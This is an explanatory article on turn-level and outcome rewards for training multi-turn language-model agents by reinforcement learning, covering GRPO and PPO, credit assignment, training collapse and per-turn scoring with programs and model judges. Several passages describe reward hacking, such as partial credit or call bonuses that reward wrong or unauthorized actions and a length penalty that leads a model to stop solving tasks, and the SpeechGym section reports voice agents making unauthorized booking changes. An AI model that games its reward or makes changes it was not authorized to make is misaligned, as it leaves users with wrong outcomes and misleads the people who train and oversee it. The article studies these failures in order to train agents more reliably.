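# Turn-level rewards in multi-turn dialogue and agentic reinforcement learning

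## What a turn is and how models are trained on rewards

A turn-level reward is a score for one turn of a longer conversation or task, such as a single reply to a customer or a single query to a database. An outcome reward is one score for the whole conversation or task, given at the end. Both are used to train language models by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to act in ways that scored highly.

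When developers first applied reinforcement learning to chat models, around 2022, the model usually wrote one response and received one score for it. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes two later phases. From 2023, developers trained models on long chains of reasoning with checkable answers. From 2024, they added "agentic" training, in which a model browses, calls tools or talks with a user over 10 to 100 turns or more. A single score at the end of so many turns gives little information about which turns contributed to it. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for dividing such a score among the parts of an attempt. Of these, 31 address agentic or mixed settings.

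### Tokens, steps, turns and episodes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning step is a sequence of tokens that forms one part of the model's reasoning, such as a line of a calculation. A turn is one complete model output followed by the response of a user, tool or environment. An episode is the whole conversation or task attempt, and a trajectory is the record of an episode.

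Airline customer service gives a convenient example. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test in which a model works as an airline's agent. It has a written policy to follow, a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and a customer whose part a second language model plays. Suppose the customer wants a later flight. The assistant might need four turns:

| Turn | What the model outputs | What comes back |
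|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call that looks up the booking | The reservation details |
| 2 | A call that searches for flights | A list of flights |
| 3 | A message that describes one flight and asks the customer to confirm | "Yes, please" |
| 4 | A call that changes the booking | The updated reservation |

The three database calls correspond to real tools in τ²-bench, the test's successor. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists them as get_reservation_details, search_direct_flight and update_reservation_flights. Any of the four turns may contain several reasoning steps. For instance, the model may work out which dates and airports fit the request before it searches.

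Researchers do not all use the word "turn" this way. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats everything the model generates in one call as a single action, which matches the definition above. In *MUA-RL* (2025), a turn is one exchange with the user, however many database calls it contains. Bolin (2026) uses the word the same way when describing OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and notes that one turn could include hundreds of tool calls. By this definition, the flight change takes two turns because the customer speaks twice.

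A turn reward scores more than a single reasoning step but less than a whole episode. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes process reward models, which typically mark each reasoning step as incorrect (−1), neutral (0) or correct (+1). An outcome reward scores the episode by its final result. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the outcome of a flight booking is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent told the customer. Yao and colleagues similarly give an episode a reward of 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. A turn reward for the flight search would grade the query and its results, but not each thought that led to the query.

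The middle level can reveal mistakes that the outcome doesn't. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 on their test even if it acts without the explicit confirmation the policy requires. An assistant that skipped turn 3 and guessed the right flight would leave the database in the same state as one that asked.

### The turn-level decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a decision process with states, actions, transitions and rewards. At the level of turns, the state is the history so far. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) writes the state before turn $t$ as

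$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the task, each $a$ is an earlier action and each $o$ is the observation that followed it. The action $a_t$ is the model's whole reply. The transition is the response $o_t$ of the user or tool, which joins the history together with $a_t$ to form the next state. In the airline test a database tool always responds to the same call in the same way, while the simulated customer's replies vary at random. Finally, the turn yields a reward $r_t$, which may be zero.

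The history leaves out some information that matters. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) divides the hidden information in the airline task into the contents of the database and the customer's identity, preferences and progress, which may emerge only gradually. This makes the task "partially observable". *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) handles this by defining the process over the interaction history, which the agent has, instead of the environment's true state.

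Choosing the tokens within a turn is itself a smaller decision process. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) treats a turn as one high-level action and each token within it as a low-level action. The probability of a turn is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also counts the environment's feedback as part of the action. This difference matters little in training, because developers normally update the model only on tokens it wrote. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by masking the environment's tokens out of the calculation.

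What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of present and later rewards. For an episode of $T$ turns, the return from turn $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards in the return. If the flight change earns a single reward of 1 at turn 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return from turn 1 is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models, that return is 1. With $\gamma = 0$, each turn's return is just its own reward, so the first three turns have a return of zero.

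### From returns to model updates

A model's policy, $\pi_\theta$, is its probability distribution over outputs given a state, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. Policy gradient methods sample some episodes and then shift the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The gradient on the right is the change in weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely, and the return determines how large a step to take. Estimates of this quantity are noisy because they use few sampled episodes, and rewards that can only be 0 or 1 make the noise worse.

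A baseline reduces the noise. It is a number $b(s_t)$ that depends on the state but not on the action, and it turns the weight on each action into

$$G_t - b(s_t).$$

Subtracting the baseline changes the update from each sample, so that an action gains probability only if it led to more reward than the baseline. The average update stays the same, because the extra term averages to zero over the policy's own actions.

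The natural baseline is the return that the model can expect from that state, and the comparison with it has its own name, the advantage:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V$ is the expected return from the state, and $Q$ is the expected return if the model takes this particular action and then continues as usual. Suppose the assistant completes 60% of flight changes from the point just before turn 3, but 80% once it has asked the customer to confirm. The advantage of asking is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Training raises the probability of an action with a positive advantage and lowers it for one with a negative advantage. Since a turn is a string of tokens, the same advantage can multiply the update for every token in it.

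Nobody knows the true values of $Q$ and $V$, so algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

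where $G$, without a subscript, is the number of attempts. Take four attempts at the flight change that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (This uses the standard deviation as *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) writes it, with division by the number of attempts; dividing by one fewer would give about ±0.87.)

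Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's number. If the second attempt found the right booking, found a suitable flight, asked the customer and then failed on the last call, all four of its turns still get −1.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails, because scores on those tasks vary little. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets +1.73 with the division and +0.75 without it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a widely used variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division to avoid a biased update. The drawback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is less weight on hard tasks where only a few attempts succeed, and those rare successes may be the most worth learning from.

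Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older than GRPO and limits how far one batch of episodes can move the model. For each token it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the episode. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely. GRPO borrows this clipping.

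PPO's way of estimating the advantage is different, though. It trains a critic, a second model that predicts the future return from each point in the text. The basic ingredient is the gap between one prediction and the next,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l},$$

and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how many later gaps count. In practice the critic makes a prediction at every token, but one per turn is enough to show the idea. Say that it puts the chance of a successful flight change at 0.5 before turn 1, 0.6 before turn 2, 0.6 before turn 3 and 0.8 before turn 4, and that the change then succeeds for a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 1$ the gaps are 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. If $\lambda$ is 0, these are the advantages, and the search in turn 2 gets nothing. If $\lambda$ is 1, each advantage is the final reward minus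 the prediction: 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. So a critic can tell turns apart where GRPO cannot, but only as well as it predicts. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for doing without one. The critic is typically about as large as the model in training, which is expensive, and it has to learn accurate predictions for every token when usually only the last token receives a score.

### Three reward layouts

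Once turns have scores, developers must decide when to pay them out. Wei and colleagues distinguish three layouts. A terminal reward consists of the outcome reward alone. A delayed reward adds the turn scores to the outcome reward and pays the sum at the end. Per-turn rewards pay each score at the turn that earned it. If the first three turns of the flight change score 0.2 each and a correct final booking scores 1, the layouts look like this:

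| Layout | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Per-turn | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The delayed and per-turn layouts have equal returns over the whole episode and differ only in when the reward arrives. Wei and colleagues call them return-equivalent. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) defines two decision processes as return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and give every policy the same expected return from the start. Such processes have the same best policies. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the delayed sum in Wei and colleagues' formula already discounts each turn's score, so the two returns match only if the training code does not discount the sum again.

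The terminal layout is not equivalent to them. An attempt with three good turns and a failed final call returns 0 under the terminal layout and 0.6 under the others, so adding turn scores can change which behaviour is best.

The timing of rewards still matters when training uses a limited number of episodes. The return from turn 4 is 1.6 under the delayed layout, which includes 0.6 for earlier turns, and 1 under the per-turn layout. In code, the layouts differ only in which token holds each reward. Wei and colleagues' version of PPO places the outcome reward on the last token of the episode and each intermediate reward on the last token of its turn. In their experiments, training with the per-turn layout was more stable and gave better results.

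### Turn reward and turn credit

A turn reward is a score for a single turn. Turn credit is an estimate of how much the turn changed the final outcome, and the two can differ. Looking up the booking in turn 1 may earn its 0.2 every time. But if the model almost always makes that call, the call doesn't explain why some attempts succeed and others fail, so its credit is near zero. In turn 3, the assistant might ask clumsily whether the change is for one passenger or two. A judge (a language model prompted to score the turn) could give the question a lower score for its tone, even though asking it prevented a wrong booking.

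Zhang defines credit as a comparison: return to the same state, replace the turn with an alternative, let the episode continue, and take the average difference in final reward,

$$c_t = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a'_t], \qquad a'_t \sim q.$$

The answer depends on $q$, the source of alternatives. If the alternatives come from the model's own policy and the outcome is the only reward, with no discounting, credit equals the advantage. If the alternative is to skip the turn, the call in turn 1 looks essential, because the assistant may not be able to change a booking it hasn't found.

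The boundary is less clear in practice. Zhang treats process reward models as a form of credit assignment because a score for each step divides up the final reward. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that step labels record whether a step is correct, and a correct step may not mean that the model is on the right path. For example, a model can run a flight search correctly but for the wrong day. Zhang also gives a stricter standard that fits this case better, under which scores from judges and process reward models are only proxies for credit until someone checks them against what happens when the episode continues.

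## Why one reward at the end of many turns makes training unstable

The flight change takes four turns, but Zhang estimates that an agent repairing software typically takes 20 to 100 or more. Outcome rewards become harder to learn from as episodes get longer, for several reasons that call for different remedies.

### Groups that fail together

Suppose that each turn goes right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that one bad turn ruins the episode. An episode of 40 turns then succeeds with probability $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. A group of eight attempts is useful to GRPO only if their rewards differ. The chance that all eight fail is

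$$(1 - 0.9^{40})^8 \approx 0.89.$$

In such a group every reward equals the group's mean. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. An attempt that went wrong at turn 39 gets the same zero as one that went wrong at turn 2. Shorter episodes rarely have this problem:

| Turns | Episodes that succeed | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
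| 4 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 89% |

(At four turns, the identical groups are nearly all groups in which every attempt succeeded.)

If per-turn accuracy rises modestly to 95%, 13% of 40-turn episodes succeed, and every episode fails in only a third of groups. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which makes success more common than in this example. But real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes uniform failure more common for the same average success rate.

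Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in their work on *EvoTrainer*, a system in which an AI agent diagnoses training runs and proposes changes to them. In one series of runs, the system trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software repositories. When the reward was correctness alone, 55% of groups had almost no variation in reward. This fell to 50% after the system added rewards for searching before editing and testing after editing, and to 27.5% after it added a judge's score for following instructions. The share of valid attempts that passed hidden tests rose from 31.0% to 36.3% and then 38.2%, although other training settings also changed.

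More variation does not guarantee a better signal. If all eight attempts fail the tests and differ only in the judge's score, the update teaches the model to follow instructions in the way the judge scores highly, which may not help it fix the bug.

### Noise that grows with the number of turns

Groups with mixed results do give a signal, but a noisy one. With an outcome reward $R$ and a baseline $b$, one episode contributes

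$$\hat{g} = (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t, \qquad z_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Statisticians call the gradient $z_t$ the score of an action, in a sense unrelated to rewards. The variance of the sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_t z_t\Big) = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}(z_t) + 2\sum_{t<u} \mathrm{Cov}(z_t, z_u).$$

If the model samples its actions from its current policy, the covariances are zero, because each action's score averages to zero regardless of what happened earlier. If each turn also has a variance of about $\sigma^2$, the total variance over $T$ turns is about $T\sigma^2$.

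Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, extend this to the whole update:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(R) \cdot T\sigma^2.$$

For this step they assume that the final reward is only weakly correlated with any single action, and that the action scores are approximately uncorrelated with each other. Under these assumptions, and if the reward's variance stays the same, an update from a 40-turn episode has ten times the variance of one from a 4-turn episode. Developers would need ten times as many episodes to average the noise down to the same level.

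These conditions often fail. One decisive turn, such as choosing the wrong booking, can correlate strongly with the outcome. The variance of the reward also changes with episode length. For a reward of 0 or 1, it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. In the example above, this variance falls from 0.226 at 4 turns to 0.015 at 40, so $T \cdot \mathrm{Var}(R)$ falls from 0.90 to 0.58.

Learning still gets harder, because the useful signal shrinks much faster than the noise. A turn can affect the result only if all the other turns succeed, which has a 73% chance of happening in a 4-turn episode and a 1.6% chance in a 40-turn one.

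Zhang suggests that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. But Zhang warns in the same survey that there is no "universal horizon-only multiplier" for variance, which depends on more than the number of turns. It also depends on the baseline, on how action scores vary together and on which episodes the model produces. The factor of 100 is therefore best read as an illustration under simple assumptions.

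Zheng and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the length of the task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 blank cells. The model could fill at most one cell per turn and received a reward only at the end. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three evaluation runs, with the better of two GRPO configurations:

| Model | 5 blanks | 10 blanks | 15 blanks |
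|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.5 | 31.3 | 10.4 |
| GRPO | 85.4 | 67.7 | 40.6 |
| PPO | 90.6 | 56.3 | 0.0 |

Longer puzzles were harder for every model, but the gain from GRPO was largest at the middle length. It was 22 points with 5 blanks, 36 with 10 and 30 with 15. PPO did best on the shortest puzzles and failed completely on the longest. Zheng and colleagues attribute that failure to the critic, which did not learn to predict success from final rewards alone. Their own method, which tests random changes to the model's weights instead of computing gradients through each action, solved 53.1% of the longest puzzles.

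Noise can also build up within one long turn. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar analysis to tokens and compare the growing variance of the sum to a random walk. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on single-turn reasoning problems. Under several common methods, the model improved for hundreds of steps before its gradient suddenly became much larger and its test scores fell. Turn-level rewards would not have helped, since each episode had only one turn. Dividing an episode's update by its length, as some versions of GRPO do, doesn't remove the problem either, because it shrinks the signal along with the noise.

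### A baseline that goes out of date

GRPO's baseline, the average reward of the group, estimates the chance of success at the start of the episode. GRPO uses this same estimate at every later turn, when the chance of success may be very different.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, calculated what this costs. For a state $s$, let $b^*$ be the baseline that makes the update least noisy, and let $b$ be any other baseline that does not depend on the action. Then

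$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}_b \mid s) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}_{b^*} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z\rVert^2 \mid s\big]\,(b - b^*)^2,$$

where $\hat{g}_b$ is the contribution of a single action to the update, using baseline $b$, and $z$ is its action score. The excess variance grows with the square of the gap, so a baseline that is twice as far off adds four times as much.

The best baseline is an average of the return in which actions with larger gradients count for more:

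$$b^*(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z\rVert^2 \hat{Q} \mid s\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z\rVert^2 \mid s\big]},$$

with $\hat{Q}$ standing for the sampled return. Computing this for a language model is too expensive in practice. If the size of the gradient has little to do with the return, however, $b^*$ is close to $V(s)$, the expected return from the current state. Jiang and colleagues use $V(s)$ as a stand-in for the best baseline in the rest of their analysis.

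Suppose that the airline assistant completes 60% of flight changes, so GRPO's baseline is about 0.6. In one attempt the assistant searches for the wrong day, and its chance of success drops to 5%. In another, the customer has confirmed the right flight, and the chance is 95%. The noise at each point depends on the average of $(R-b)^2$:

| Baseline | Chance is now 5% | Chance is now 95% |
|---|---|---|
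| Expected return from this state | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| None | 0.050 | 0.950 |
| Average from the start, 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.170 |

After the wrong search, GRPO's baseline makes the update seven times as noisy as it would be with no baseline. Almost any action the assistant then takes gets a weight of −0.6, including a sensible attempt to correct the date. In the rare cases where an attempt succeeds, its actions get +0.4. These errors cancel out over many episodes, but a training batch contains only a few.

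In a question-answering task with a search engine, Jiang and colleagues grouped states in which the model had seen the same search results. They estimated the chance of success from each group and compared it with the average from the start. The gap between the two could grow large as they allowed more turns.

In Jiang and colleagues' main experiments on this task, which allowed four turns, GRPO's reward collapsed abruptly during training. PPO was steadier but slower, because its critic needed time to learn. They saved each model every 50 steps and reported the best version. By that measure, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.5% accuracy with GRPO and 40.5% with PPO, but GRPO's results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points against 1.5. Frequent saving therefore limits the damage from a collapse but doesn't make the outcome of a run predictable. As a remedy,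 Jiang and colleagues propose estimating the value of each action by looking back from successful episodes.

### The echo trap

The best-known account of such a collapse dates from 2025. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small models in four environments:

- **Bandit:** the model chooses once between two options. One always pays 0.15, while the other pays 1 a quarter of the time.
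- **Sokoban:** the model pushes a box to a target and cannot pull it back.
- **Frozen Lake:** the model crosses a slippery grid on which two moves in three go sideways.
- **WebShop:** the model searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a request.

The WebShop model had 3 billion parameters, and the other models had 0.5 billion. Episodes lasted at most five turns. For each update, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of eight starting points. They ran the experiments with both PPO and GRPO.

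In Bandit and Sokoban, the models improved at first and then collapsed. Early answers in Bandit contained varied reasoning about what the options might mean, but later ones repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap", in which training strengthens a few patterns that earned reward early and the model stops trying others.

In the PPO runs, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task usually fell before the average reward did. Once the size of the gradient spiked, a run was unlikely to recover.

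| Environment | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest near step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

The spread in rewards gave about 50 steps' warning in two environments and none in the third. A low spread is also ambiguous, because a model that has mastered a task gets the same reward every time. In Frozen Lake, the spread dropped while performance was close to its best.

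Wang and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by filtering. At each step, they trained only on the starting points whose rewards varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented collapse during the run. Filtering helped GRPO less. It removes starting points that contain little information, but it can't provide a training signal for a task that the model always fails.

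Of the three small environments, only Frozen Lake combines several turns with a single final reward, so they only partly fit Zhang's description of the echo trap as a failure under "sparse episode feedback". Bandit has one turn, so its reward isn't delayed. Sokoban scores every action, although the GRPO version adds those scores into one total for the episode. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was steadier than PPO.

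Wang and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning shrank during training, from 307 tokens per response to 90 over 200 steps in Sokoban. They suspect this happened because a delayed reward doesn't separate sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. That may explain the drop in Sokoban, but reasoning also shrank from 66 tokens to 18 in the Bandit task, which has only one turn.

### A rising score can hide the problem

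By current standards, RAGEN's models were tiny and its episodes short. More recently, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software repositories, in episodes of dozens of turns. Between steps 75 and 125 of one run, the share of valid attempts that passed hidden tests rose from 29.7% to 33.3%, while the average number of turns more than doubled, from about 36 to 76.

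By step 125, 61% of attempts took more than 70 turns, up from 8% at the start of training. Chen and colleagues also used a filter to count attempts that went wrong in recognizable ways, such as giving up within three turns without editing anything or continuing past 60 turns without solving the task. That count rose from 23 to 194. They diagnosed an echo trap and rejected the run, even though its test score was higher than the 31.5% of the version they kept.

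The case shows that repetitive behaviour can spread while the outcome improves. The run's score had not yet fallen when Chen and colleagues rejected it, so it is unclear whether the run would have collapsed later.

Rewarding shorter episodes made training less stable in EvoTrainer, which multiplied the correctness reward by a factor that fell from 1 to 0.7 as an attempt used up its allowed turns. The average attempt shrank from 37 turns to 7 within 50 steps, and to a single turn by step 150, when the model solved nothing. Every group then had identical rewards, so GRPO had no signal to recover from. The correctness reward gave partial credit and still averaged about 0.5, so the model could receive it without fixing anything. A comparison run with partial credit but no length factor remained usable for hundreds of steps.

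### When outcome rewards are enough

Training on outcome rewards sometimes works. In Wang and colleagues' WebShop experiment, both PPO and GRPO improved quickly without the additional stabilizing measures. They point out that the model already had useful knowledge of language and shopping, and that its rewards were high from the start. This is consistent with the fact that a model that succeeds fairly often produces many groups with mixed results. However, they trained on WebShop for only 100 steps because its long texts made training slow. In Bandit, the reward did not peak until step 120, so longer training on WebShop could still have collapsed.

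A critic can also help, since it gives later turns their own baseline. In Bandit and Sokoban, PPO collapsed later than GRPO and reached higher performance. But a critic is useful only where it can learn to predict success. Frozen Lake's random slips make prediction difficult, which Wang and colleagues think is probably why PPO was unstable there. Successes were rare in the longest Sudoku puzzles, and PPO left the model worse than before training.

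### Malformed turns

Tool output can also cause training to collapse, largely regardless of when the reward arrives. It can look unlike anything the model would write, and after several rounds of it, the model becomes more likely to produce improbable tokens, including repetitive or meaningless ones. *SimpleTIR*, a 2025 method for training models that reason with the help of code, deals with "void turns", in which the model produces neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer.

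Improbable tokens produce large gradients. Li and colleagues approximate the squared size of a token's gradient by

$$1 - 2\pi(y) + \sum_{v} \pi(v)^2,$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the token that the model chose and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary. Suppose that the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. The formula gives 0.0002 for the likely token and 1.96 for the unlikely one, which is almost 10,000 times as much. A malformed turn with many improbable tokens can therefore dominate an update.

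These gradients also make the other problems worse. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, the squared size of the gradient multiplies the error in the baseline, so a poor baseline does the most damage where the model produces improbable text. SimpleTIR excludes any episode that contains a void turn from the update. According to Jiang and colleagues, the size of the gradients is one reason such filters can prevent collapse.

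Giving each turn its own reward would not remove the instability caused by improbable tokens, because their gradients are large whether the reward comes immediately or 40 turns later. Discarding malformed episodes does not help when all eight attempts in a group are well formed but fail.

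## Scoring each turn with automatic checks and model judges

When every attempt in a group fails, they all receive the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from, even though the attempts may have gone very differently. One assistant may find the booking and a suitable flight before it fails, while another never gets past a mistyped reservation number. The most direct way to use such differences is to score each turn, with either a checking program or a language model judge.

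### What a program can check

The simplest checks test whether a tool call works. *StepTool* (2024), an early method, rewards each tool call for succeeding and for contributing to the task. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) splits validity into three equally weighted levels: the tool exists, the call includes every required parameter in the right format, and the call runs without an error. A flight search that leaves out the date scores about 0.33, and a well-formed search that returns an error scores about 0.66. *RODS* (2026) uses penalty codes, from −3 for broken formatting to −1 for a well-formed call that fails when it runs. It uses these only in the first stage of training and later rewards the share of turns that the model resolves.

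These checks require a list of tools and a working environment, but no knowledge of what the customer wants, so a search for the wrong day scores as well as a search for the right one. To tell them apart, a program needs a reference to compare the call with. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes the reference supplied with τ-bench tasks, which lists the correct tool calls and their arguments. *DeepTool* (2026) needs a full expert demonstration of each task. It gives the model the expert's history up to some step and compares the model's next action with the expert's. The reasoning may differ but the action has to match, so a different series of actions leading to the same booking would earn less.

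Partial credit for a near match can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the customer wants a later flight and the assistant calls the cancellation tool with the correct reservation number, a reward that adds up the matching parts would still give credit for the number. *MATCH* (2026) prevents this by counting arguments only when the tool name is correct.

For search agents, the corresponding check is whether a search found useful information. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes StepSearch, which adds a series of sub-questions to each training question. The method rewards each search for the information gained and penalizes redundant searches.

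A program can also check the resulting state instead of the calls themselves. In an example from *RC-GRPO* (2026), the agent must move one file and delete another. It does both correctly but then recreates the deleted file. It has made every required call, but the attempt gets a reward of 0 because the final state is wrong.

The checks differ in when they can run and in what the developer must know about the task:

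| Check | When it can run | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The call is valid and runs | Once the tool responds | Tool definitions and a working tool |
| The call matches a correct one | At the turn, or at the end if the order may vary | A list of correct calls |
| The search found useful information | Once the results arrive | Sub-questions or reference documents |
| The database changed as required | After any turn that changes it | The required state |

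Developers must also decide how much these scores should count. *TIER* (2026) gives a correct final answer five times the weight of a successful execution. When correct answers had a lower weight, the model learned to produce valid calls without correct answers, and training stalled. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gives a bonus only for a successful call that changes something and that the agent has not already made. This removes the reward for repeating a lookup, but a necessary first lookup also gets no bonus.

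### SpeechGym: a tenth of a point per call

In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a very simple check to train a 30-billion-parameter voice agent. The agent listens to a simulated customer, replies in speech and calls tools in text. Most of the tasks come from τ²-bench, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets every condition of the task.

Speech makes these tasks much harder. The untrained agent misunderstood a detail such as a name or an order number in 32% of spoken attempts and 2% of text attempts. Almost all attempts failed, and with an outcome reward alone, only 16% of groups had any variation in reward.

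Fan and colleagues added 0.1 for each tool call that succeeded and subtracted 0.1 for each one that failed. This suits the problem well, because a misheard order number usually leads to a failed call. In their example, four failed attempts that would each have scored 0 instead score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The mean is now 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.148, so GRPO's formula gives:

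| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with call scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | +1.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −1.52 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.51 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.17 |

(This treats each attempt as a whole. SpeechGym calculates a return from each turn, with a discount factor of 0.99, so turns within an attempt can also differ.)

The share of groups that carried a gradient rose from 16% to 99.6%. But the update now makes the behaviour in attempt 1 more likely, even though that attempt failed. Its score means it made three more successful calls than failed ones. The agent may have found the customer, the booking and a suitable flight, or it may have looked up the same booking three times. The agent also earns 0.1 when it mishears a date and successfully searches for the wrong day, or when it makes an unauthorized change that the database accepts.

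Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies these small bonuses. Attempt 1 gets an advantage of +1.18, more than the +1 that a fully successful attempt gets in a group where half of the attempts succeed.

The trained agent doesn't seem to have exploited this. On τ-Voice, a separately built test of voice agents, its success rate rose from 24% to 53%. It made unauthorized changes in 10% of tasks, down from 23%, and its average number of turns fell from 26 to 24. These results show that training with call scores can work, but Fan and colleagues do not report a τ-Voice score for a model trained on outcomes alone, so it is unclear how much the call scores contributed.

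### How a judge produces a score

A model judge can assess qualities that are hard to check with a program, such as whether a reply misstates an airline's policy. Its prompt contains the task, the conversation and scoring instructions. The judge writes an assessment that ends in labels or numbers, which a program extracts and converts into rewards.

The developer also chooses what else the judge may read. With the correct answer and the later turns, it can recognize a mistake that looked harmless when the agent made it. The disadvantage is that it may also penalize a sensible choice that happened to turn out badly. The two systems below both give the judge this extra information. (Wei and colleagues, who compared the three reward layouts, also trained a search agent with a judge's scores.)

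### TARL: finding the major error

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, developed a method called TARL and tested it on the retail tasks in τ-bench. After each conversation, the model GPT-4.1 reads the whole exchange together with the correct tool calls. It gives each turn one of three scores:

- **1:** the turn has no problems.
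- **0:** the turn has a minor problem that the agent later corrects, or its problem follows from a major error elsewhere.
- **−1:** the turn contains a major error, such as choosing the wrong item or cancelling an order that should have stayed open.

At most one turn per conversation can get −1. In the flight example, an assistant that selects the wrong flight in turn 2 would get −1 for that turn. It would then get 0 for describing that flight to the customer in turn 3, so the same mistake doesn't count twice.

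A successful conversation gets 10 points, good turns can add up to 5 more in total, and a major error subtracts 5. A failed conversation therefore scores between 0 and 5, or between −5 and 0 if the judge finds a major error. With GRPO, Tan and colleagues add these points into one score for the conversation, so every turn gets the same advantage even though the judge evaluates turns separately.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic retail tasks. In some runs they also mixed in mathematics problems, to encourage the model to keep checking its own reasoning. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the model solved in a single attempt, and the percentage that it solved in all four of four attempts:

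| Training | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 21.7 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 51.3 | 27.0 |
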